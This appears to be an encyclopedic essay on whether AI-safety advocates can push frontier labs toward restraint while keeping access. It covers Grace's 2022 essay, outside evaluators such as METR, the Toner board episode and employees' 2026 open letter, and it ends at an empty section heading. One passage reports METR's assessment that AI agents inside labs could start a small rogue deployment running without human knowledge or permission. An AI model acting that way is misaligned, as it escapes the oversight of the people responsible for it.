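# Advocating AI Restraint While Keeping Working Relations with Frontier Labs

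## Katja Grace's 2022 essay and the fear of alienating AI researchers

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to treat the companies that build it. The most capable models come from a few firms known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people want to press these labs into restraint, meaning any deliberate slowing, limiting or halting of AI development for the sake of safety. Others want to stay on good terms with the labs and make their work safer by working closely with them. The two aims may conflict because labs control many things that safety advocates want, such as unreleased models, internal data, conversations with staff, jobs and permission to publish. Having these things is usually called access, and someone who publicly calls on a lab to stop could lose it.

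In this dispute, the inside game means seeking change through jobs, private persuasion and expert advice, within labs or governments. The outside game means public pressure, such as protests, open letters, media work and mass lobbying (the group PauseAI is a later example). The AI safety field long preferred the inside game. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a community where long blog posts, closed-door meetings and money counted for more than mainstream media, and people worried that public attention might set off a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

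### Safety and capabilities at the same parties

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to explain why so few AI safety people were calling for a slowdown. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, also titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one happy community. Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club do "fossil fuel safety", they all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg perhaps gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. Alexander wrote that AI already worked this way. Capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, mixed freely with safety researchers, who try to keep it from becoming dangerous, and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

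The ties went back to the founding of the labs. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Safety researchers from OpenAI had left to start Anthropic, which raised $580 million, mostly (by Alexander's account) from people convinced by its safety pitch. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander that took its title from his phrase, added a philosophical reason. It argued that both groups wanted a technological utopia, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every domain) was the best tool for reaching it, and differed mainly over how hard it would be to make AGI safe. On this reading, safety researchers resemble the environmentalists who scrub coal smoke and prevent pipeline leaks, rather than those who want to replace coal and oil.

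Alexander listed the benefits of friendly relations with the labs. The labs paid for safety teams and let them work on the latest models. They were hearing out a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. They might one day help draft regulation, and Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, sometimes said he might slow down as superintelligence came near. Open conflict with the labs could put all of this at risk.

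Many readers took Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as a case against slowing AI. In September 2022, in a note preserved in an archive entry on the post, he called it an overview of opinions and not a strong defence of one side. In March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI and said he did not oppose slowing it. The confusion is understandable, since the post had called the argument for breaking with the labs "pretty slim".

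### What the objection claimed

The worry about relations contained at least three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One was the moral argument that campaigning against the labs would betray friends, because the labs had been good to the safety community. Alexander put the choice under the heading "Cooperate / Defect", terms from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated.

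Another was the prediction that a push for regulation would make AI researchers hostile to safety work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had made it in a comment under an earlier post, *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety*. He expected the push to fail, because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases, and, worse, to make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Alexander's version was that safety work recruits from students, academics and open-source programmers, who felt neutral or positive about it in 2022 but might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

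The Astral Codex Ten post's remaining claim was that a campaign of shame hurts the companies most capable of feeling shame, which in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to firms that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. Alexander asked whether one would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he said he had made up. Commenters under another 2022 post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, similarly argued that a company that lets safety concerns slow it will fall behind, and that the safety-minded people inside it will lose their influence over what happens.

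### Grace's replies

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, first answered Alexander in an interview with Michael Trazzi, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Her full answer, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), appeared on 22 December 2022 and went through a long list of reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI. She guessed that some attempt was probably worthwhile, but mainly she wanted people to think about it before ruling it out. She complained that people were enthusiastic about tackling the enormous difficulties of technical safety work but resigned to the difficulties of slowing down.

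Grace answered the charge of betrayal by arguing that pushing for caution is cooperative. AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and many already agree that AI might do so. She pointed to a survey she had worked on, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI. Someone who pushes for caution is therefore helping many researchers get what they want. She also argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so demanding caution does not violate their rights. She found it odd that "cooperation" should mean that safety people keep quiet about their interests while capabilities people, as their side of the bargain, build the dangerous technology.

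This reply also weakens Byrnes's prediction, though less strongly, because people who share a fear are less likely to hate those who voice it. In the interview, Grace put the survey's response rate at roughly 15%, and a researcher who assigns a 5% chance to extinction can still resent a campaign to regulate his field. Company leaders also control access, not the median conference author. One early commenter on the essay thought that lab staff, weighted by their power, were on average keen to race to the front, and that companies would much more readily open their models to safety testing than stop.

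In her second reply, Grace granted that people who run AI projects might react badly to a push for slower progress, but wrote that the concern should then be put as "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". A decent person should refrain from betrayal even when no one would retaliate, whereas a risk of punishment can be weighed and may be worth taking. Grace added that talk of defection makes a bad reaction more likely, just as a man who describes every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" will end up with a hurt partner, though the evenings were innocent. These are arguments against the moral claim, not against the prediction that labs would retaliate. Grace did not try to estimate how likely retaliation was, or how much access advocates would lose.

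When people said that "we" would damage "our" relationships with the labs, they meant the AI safety community, a small group. Many people outside it also have a stake in not dying, and they have no friendships with the labs to betray. So even if safety researchers owed the labs their silence, others could do the advocating. This answers the betrayal claim well. It only partly answers the fear of losing access, because a lab has less reason to shut out a researcher over a campaign run by strangers, but only if it distinguishes the researcher from the campaigners. Byrnes worried that AI researchers would blame the safety community as a whole. Leaving advocacy to outsiders also does not help the careful companies, because a boycott or a law slows them just as much whoever asked for it.

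Grace gave counterexamples to Byrnes's view that regulation of useful research never happens. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear energy, human cloning and the genetic modification of food all advanced far more slowly than they could have. An insider could also act on several of her proposals for AI, such as persuading labs to publish less or to agree on when to hold back a model. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted that she had little evidence for it.

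She was more sceptical about the value of working inside a lab. If superhuman systems will pursue bad goals no matter who switches them on, that person's good values make little difference. Yet she hedged: "I'd still pay a lot to be in the room to try."

### Must the careful companies win?

The argument for sparing careful companies assumes that AI development is an arms race: somebody will build the technology, and what counts is who gets there first. Grace examined the assumption with three small games. In each, two players own ten units apiece and choose whether to build, at a cost of one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", any building at all destroys both players' holdings. The "safety-or-suicide race" mixes the two: if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the arms-race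 rules apply. Her rules give one player these expected payoffs:

| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the bottom row, a lone builder loses 1 by building, then has a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 50% chance of gaining 10, for an expected payoff of −1. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, through extinction or the other player's victory. If both build, each loses 1 and has a 50% chance of losing 10, for an expected payoff of −6.

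Building is always a player's best choice in the arms race and never in the suicide race. In the safety-or-suicide race, each player does best by matching the other. If the rival abstains, abstaining yields 0 and building yields −1. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10. Both players prefer the outcome in which neither builds, and once there, neither has a reason to start building.

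How much this helps the case for restraint depends on the chance of doom, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so if the rival abstains, abstaining is better only when *p* is above 45%. If the rival builds, building is better until *p* reaches 90%. Grace told Trazzi that her own estimate of AI destroying the world was about 7%, and at 7% the game is a plain arms race. Grace warned that she had made the numbers up, and one of them is surely wrong, because extinction in the game is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is a loss of about 120 units instead of 10, mutual abstention holds even at 7%. But making extinction worse changes nothing if the rival is going to build anyway, because the danger is already present and, under the game's rules, a second builder does not add to it.

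Alexander's worry holds if nothing will stop the competitor. But if the competitor would hold back when others did, talking to it is a better strategy than shielding one's own side from criticism. Grace argued that people had assumed, without checking, that nothing would stop the competitor.

She also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unaligned AGI (one whose makers failed to give it safe goals) has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a player that puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of finishing first. Putting all its effort into safety is still the player's best move, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and in the model a safer winner is worth more than a better chance of winning. Grace thought the models were probably not very good.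 This result depends heavily on the assumption that half the safety work carries over. Alexander had noted that Mark Zuckerberg called warnings of existential risk "irresponsible", and a company with that attitude might use far less of other people's safety research.

### Early replies and a later verdict

Leaving feasibility aside, alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave two general reasons to doubt the value of a slowdown. First, computing power and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so a misaligned AI that arrived afterwards could take over more easily. Second, restraint would fall mostly on the safety-conscious. If the public demanded limits on computing for companies that aim at AGI, the limits might bind the firms with safety teams and miss those that dismiss talk of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. This example is stronger than Alexander's point about shame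 because it applies to law as well as to social pressure, and any answer to it would depend on how the law defines its targets. Shah also thought his own limited time was better spent on alignment techniques.

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, gave a more encouraging response in a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a post sharing the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brundage complained that Grace had grouped very different things together, some of them already happening and some of them not really slowdowns. But he also saw room for a lot more restraint without stopping deployment or "otherwise significantly compromising lab interests". He thought better safety was limited mostly by a lack of good ideas and people to carry them out, though he added that this could change. If he was right, some restraint was compatible with good relations in 2022, and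 the dispute concerned only measures that would harm the labs' interests. Buck Shlegeris later drew a similar distinction between moderate and radical safety advocates.

About a year and a half after the essay came out, a reviewer who had read it in draft said his best guess was that it had been very influential. Around the time of publication, he and many others had changed strategy, and slowing AI had become a much more common goal. This is one participant's impression, and other causes were at work, since ChatGPT had come out three weeks before the essay. He ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 but disliked some of what followed. People around him had begun to argue for a slowdown more rhetorically, citing job losses, copyright and disinformation, which would also count against many technologies that pose no comparable danger. He thought alliances with people who held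 those concerns were probably a good idea, but found it hard to stay in one without starting to blur his beliefs with theirs.

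## Outside researchers who depend on company access

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in part that people who don't need public allies can more easily keep their own beliefs separate from those of their allies. Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade AI company staff to adopt safety measures. He called people who work this way moderates. They assume that a company will spend little on safety, so they look for relatively cheap measures and try to raise that budget a little. Radicals, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want costly restrictions on AI development. The labels describe strategies, not opinions of the labs. Shlegeris himself was excited about many radical projects, and he described AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the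 destruction of the world".

### What an informed audience does for judgement

Shlegeris argued that the work affects the person who does it. A moderate talks to lab staff who know the subject and their own company. They find the weak step in a flimsy argument and think less of whoever made it. If they stay unconvinced, the moderate can look for better evidence. A radical talks mainly to policymakers and the public, who know less and whose attention the radical must first win. Shlegeris thought this drew radicals towards slogans and a show of confidence, whereas he could add all the caveats he believed in and say his harshest things in private.

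Moderates also make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them. Someone who campaigns for sweeping change seldom gets that feedback, and people who only pretend to agree can fool such a campaigner more easily. (Shlegeris admitted that moderates had had this problem too.)

He cautioned that the advantages do not show that moderates have the right strategy. He also thought that working inside an AI company carries substantial risks to judgement, which he avoids by working outside. His evidence was his own experience and his impression of the radicals he knew, rather than a comparison of the two groups' track records.

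Shlegeris agreed with the common complaint that moderates become too friendly with the companies. People find it harder to see their friends as doing harm, and lab staff will not necessarily correct this bias, because they have the same reasons to think well of themselves. Lab staff may also be the wrong audience. If safety requires a law, legislators and voters must understand the argument, however little they know at the start. Not everyone can get an informed audience, either. One commenter sympathetic to PauseAI had found it hard to have two-way conversations with lab staff.

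Another commenter compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Almost all of the benefits Shlegeris describes would apply even more to working as a physicist, so they might come from choosing easier questions. Finding an easily implemented measure that a lab will accept is much easier than working out how to change the governance of AI. A defender of the post answered that both camps need to know many of the same things, such as how fast AI will improve, but then conceded that this answer was about half wrong. The objection seriously weakens any use of the argument as career advice, because getting good feedback on a small problem does not make it the right problem to work on.

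Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that moderates "are selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", while reality does not depend on what sounds reasonable. He took his examples from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work: "bio anchors", Ajeya Cotra's forecast with a median date of 2050 for AGI, and a report by Joseph Carlsmith that put the risk from AI at 5%. Yudkowsky got some facts wrong and accepted the corrections. The forecast dated from 2020, not 2021, and the 80% figure he took from Carlsmith was for strong incentives to build a narrowly defined kind of system, not for whether anyone would try to build AI agents. Another commenter pointed out that bio anchors had given roughly a 25% chance of AGI by 2040, not very far from the 50% that Yudkowsky's own statements at the time seemed to imply.

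A more basic answer was that a moderate strategy does not require moderate beliefs. A person can think catastrophe is likely and still ask labs for measures that are easy to adopt. That is true, but the strategy could still shape the beliefs, because someone who needs the respect of lab staff has a reason to avoid conclusions the staff would find extreme.

### Partial insiders

Shlegeris had distinguished working with a company from working at one. A 2026 proposal went further, calling for more partial insiders, non-employees with some of an employee's access. It described insider status as a set of separate attributes that labs choose to bundle. An outsider could see incident reports without holding equity, or test an unreleased model without having a say over its release. The proposal acknowledged that a looser boundary between insiders and outsiders would complicate security, but noted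 that labs already seem to limit what different employees can see.

Its advice on becoming a partial insider was mostly practical: start with a small joint project, become the obvious expert on a narrow topic, keep commitments and have good security. It advised against giving up open criticism, arguing that people easily overestimate how much criticism blocks access and that the freedom to criticise is perhaps a partial insider's main advantage over an employee. It gave no examples to support the point about access.

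The best-documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to measure how much someone uses their models.

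Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) added that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The table compares the proposal's list of attributes with what METR had during those eleven weeks.

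| Attribute | What an employee might have | What METR had at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models, data and code | Model weights, training data, incident reports, the codebase | Training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but no use of those models, which METR had not requested |
| Resources | Computing power, generous usage limits, internal research tools | Free tokens, mostly spent on data analysis |
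| Information | Training techniques, plans for future models | About fifteen staff interviews, forecasts for a future model, the private version of a risk report |
| Influence | Contact with leaders, a voice or veto in decisions, permission to change code | Control over its own methods and conclusions |
| Constraints | Secrecy agreements, equity, friendships, loyalty | No payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

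### What METR could publish

Grace separated betrayal from punishment, which left the question of how likely punishment is. METR criticised Anthropic in public and went on working with it, which is some evidence on that question.

In an early trial of auditing, METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and, by its own account, lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. Some later agreements required it to submit reports to companies for approval. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could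 not make it highly robust.

Each company could also leave the exercise silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and could redact that information. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it chose to fight. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stood by its conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access changes what a researcher publishes, though by METR's account the changes were marginal.

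METR was blunter in May 2026, when it reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

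So METR did not lose its access over the criticism, and that access grew. This doesn't show that the criticism earned the access, since Anthropic had its own reasons to want a credible evaluator. Some of these were public by October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team, cited the company's September commitment to stronger outside assessment and a White House accord whose signatories had pledged to work with external evaluators. Political pressure may therefore have helped widen METR's access, but it less easily explains the first weeks, which came before the September commitment.

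Terms still varied from one job to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method, but they changed none of their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the new arrangement gave the team company equipment and workspace but still let Anthropic require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

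### The November assessment

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could state those conclusions freely. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up.

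Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. An advocate of restraint might respect that reason, since details of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor, but a company protecting its lead would also want them removed. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the material was commercially sensitive and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

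METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps protect against a company quietly burying a finding, but it does not let anyone else test the finding. Cotra, who now works at METR, had made a related complaint in a personal capacity six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, and that talk of auditing was premature until companies made structured claims about risk that an auditor could check.

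On the same day, METR published a criticism of Anthropic's public account. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also stated that the company might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with the estimate but understated the acceleration, and only someone with access to the private report could have shown this.

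METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The findings also bear on Yudkowsky's complaint. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People close to the labs had again guessed low. Yudkowsky's theory and an ordinary mistake about a hard question would explain this equally well. Either way, internal data helped METR find the error and publish a figure that made its own staff's forecasts look too low.

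### Whether METR is independent enough

Two months before the November assessment, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR had too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research centre with some of them. People also move between AI companies and METR, as Joe Benton did when he joined METR. Gyges wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

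The November criticism answers part of this, because METR's social ties did not stop it from contradicting Anthropic on a matter the company cared about. The point about authority still stands, because METR cannot assess a lab's internal data unless the lab supplies it, while a bank supervisor does not need the bank's continued goodwill. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR meets the financial requirement more clearly than the operational one.

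METR criticises findings and methods, and it wants the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessment of the risks from labs' internal use of AI, but it does not campaign for a pause. Its record is therefore good evidence that a researcher can tell a lab its risk report is wrong and keep working there, but poor evidence about what would happen to a researcher who told the lab to stop. Other people can conclude from METR's work that labs should stop, and Mowshowitz listed this among the possible responses to its figures. Such readers have no access to lose, but they cannot see the redacted evidence.

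### Helen Toner's paper

An older case ended worse for the critic. In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner about how governments and companies can make their promises credible by accepting losses. Toner worked at the centre and was also a director of OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions* cited Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude as an example of such a signal, and suggested that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners.

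The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner about the paper. He had also written to colleagues that it was damaging, because criticism from a board member carried weight and the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Both sides' accounts indicate that Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner said that after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other board members to push her out. In December 2023, *The New Yorker* had reported, citing a person familiar with Altman's view, that he admitted handling the attempt clumsily but denied trying to manipulate the board. Whether he misled the other directors is disputed, and so is his motive. The paper may have been the reason for the attempt, or it may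 have given him an opportunity to act on a wider conflict.

Toner lost her seat, but the paper was not the direct cause. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner left the board as part of the settlement. By her account, the directors had already been talking seriously about dismissing him when he tried to get her removed from the board. In its March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

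*Decoding Intentions* did not call for a pause, and only a small part of the long paper criticised OpenAI. But it compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival on safety, and METR says it tries not to invite such comparisons. Toner also had a vote on whether Altman stayed on as chief executive, which gave him a reason to want her gone that no lab has with an outside evaluator.

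## Employees who speak out, stay or resign

Employees who offend their lab may lose their jobs, the goodwill of colleagues and a say in what the lab builds, whereas an evaluator may lose an agreement. In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued that some people who join frontier labs to make AI safer should take that risk. Those who privately think the race between the labs could well end in human extinction, and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course, should say so publicly, they wrote, even if they go on working at the lab. They should also press the lab to promise not to retaliate, and tell the public if it refuses. Bagiński and Buteau wanted the rest of the safety community to praise those who join and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of those who join and keep quiet.

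Bagiński and Buteau mainly argued that labs and governments can't agree to stop together without common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. They compared this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, so a hunter who doubts the others goes after a rabbit instead. (Grace's "safety-or-suicide race" works the same way.) They also thought that silence changes people. A lab narrows an employee's options a little at a time, each compromise looks sensible at the time, and someone who joined to change the lab ends up hoping only to be better than a replacement.

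Buteau described a conversation he had had in various forms with several friends at labs. He asks the friend to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than the race. The friend fears losing colleagues' respect, and perhaps the job. Buteau replies that the request is more loyal to the employer than ordinary safety work, because an agreement would bind every lab, whereas an internal campaigner asks one lab to bear a burden alone. The friend accepts this reasoning but says colleagues will not respond to it logically.

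### Nanda's dilemma and Soares's reply

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to make the requested statement. He doubted that a ban was politically achievable or that governments would carry it out well. Even if he had agreed with the statement, he would have seen little use in making it. He expected that either nobody would notice or people inside the lab would resent the trouble it caused and listen to him less.

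Nanda thought an employee whose public remarks embarrassed a lab would probably lose permission to do media work. He did not expect a lab to fire anyone for a single remark, since that would create a martyr. Large companies let employees talk to journalists and appear on podcasts on the understanding that they will not produce embarrassing headlines, and communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast. Only someone who kept going on prominent programmes against instructions would risk dismissal. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would hurt colleagues who had said nothing.

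Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought Nanda was underestimating the signal that lab employees would send by speaking out. He argued that policymakers look to the labs to learn whether the danger is real. When lab staff say that there are risks but never that they wish everyone would stop, including themselves, officials conclude that the danger isn't serious. Soares said he had heard this reaction from several elected officials. Nanda replied that famous scientists were already warning of the danger, and that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees called for a general shutdown. Soares thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab would be enough to change what their colleagues could comfortably discuss, and that lab leaders might eventually follow.

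Nanda and Soares were closer by the end than at the start. Nanda favoured changing a lab's internal culture, but preferred a well-argued memo to a public statement. Soares agreed that for researchers without a public profile, a brave attempt inside the lab was probably better still. They still disagreed about what a well-known researcher should say on a podcast.

### Whether good relations require concealment

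Soares wanted such researchers to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better. If a lab withdrew a researcher's media permission for that, he thought the researcher should consider leaving, because staying would mean taking part in safetywashing, the use of safety work or safety staff to make risky development look responsible.

Nanda saw nothing sinister in the restrictions. He argued that audiences should assume anyone representing a large company is holding something back. He also warned against reading too much into a press office's rules, because its staff do not decide how a model is trained. But he conceded that someone who watched his recent podcast interview might draw some wrong conclusions if they believed he was speaking his mind fully.

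That concession supports part of Soares's charge. Even a listener who allows for corporate caution in general cannot tell how much any one researcher is leaving out. But the charge doesn't hold for employees who are silent because they disagree, and Nanda reminded his critics that disagreement was as plausible an explanation as corruption. One OpenAI employee in the exchange opposed a ban or pause while defending a colleague's right to call for coordination. Rewarding people for speaking out would not entirely solve the problem. Another commenter expected that people would feel pressed to say more than they believed once the community made a public stance the norm.

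Employees' accounts of the consequences of speaking out vary by lab. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable wrote, with about 70% confidence, that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. This person regularly said such things inside the company and felt they had not suffered much for it, but expected other labs to be different. A former OpenAI employee recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete that had justified it. Leo Gao repeatedly and loudly criticised the race while at OpenAI and still worked there in the summer of 2026, which surprised one of the company's critics. These accounts come from a few people who chose to share them, and people who lost influence quietly may never have learned why.

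### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Nanda, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total was more than twenty times the 50 he had thought unlikely, but the letter made a different request from the one he had been talking about. It asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. The Decoder noted that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Nanda explained that a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good".

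Signing was also unusually safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore weak evidence of what happens to employees who embarrass their managers. Even so, the GitHub user akrolsmir recorded 267 anonymous signatories alongside 867 named ones in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the public list made that day. Nearly a quarter apparently saw some risk in being identified, though they may have feared abuse from strangers rather than trouble at work.

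Speaking out together can reduce the risk to each employee, even without a chief executive's approval. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and its managers can sideline only three of them before the work suffers. Someone who signs a critical letter alone is certain to be sidelined. With 12 signatories the risk is 25% each, and with 60 it is 5%. Suppose also that every researcher is willing to sign at any risk below 10%. Then all 100 will sign if they expect more than 30 names, and none will if they expect 30 or fewer, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

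The example supports Bagiński and Buteau's point about common knowledge, which some signatories gave as their reason for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in America and China could see that the others also wanted to slow down. But signing in large numbers protects employees only from penalties that managers can impose on only a few people. It doesn't address Nanda's larger worry, that managers will lose patience with safety researchers as a group, and a long list of names could make that more likely.

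The letter's organisers attracted many signatories partly by asking for little. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised them for choosing "pace" over "pause", for asking only for preparation, and for not spelling out the danger. People could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down, or even agreeing on what might go wrong. Soares called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "a far cry from real candor". He would have had it say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

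Some signatories added candid comments of their own. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to try to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to the race. Others were much milder. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. An official who saw only the total number of signatures would not know how many signatories held each view.

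The letter's potential effect in Washington is also uncertain. One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. That reader expected this one to have little effect on government policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and can use a credible public signal to justify acting.

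Mowshowitz quoted a rough count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's higher share fits the Anthropic employee's impression that it is easier to speak candidly there, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic hires more people who are worried about AI.

### Three departures, and two people who stayed

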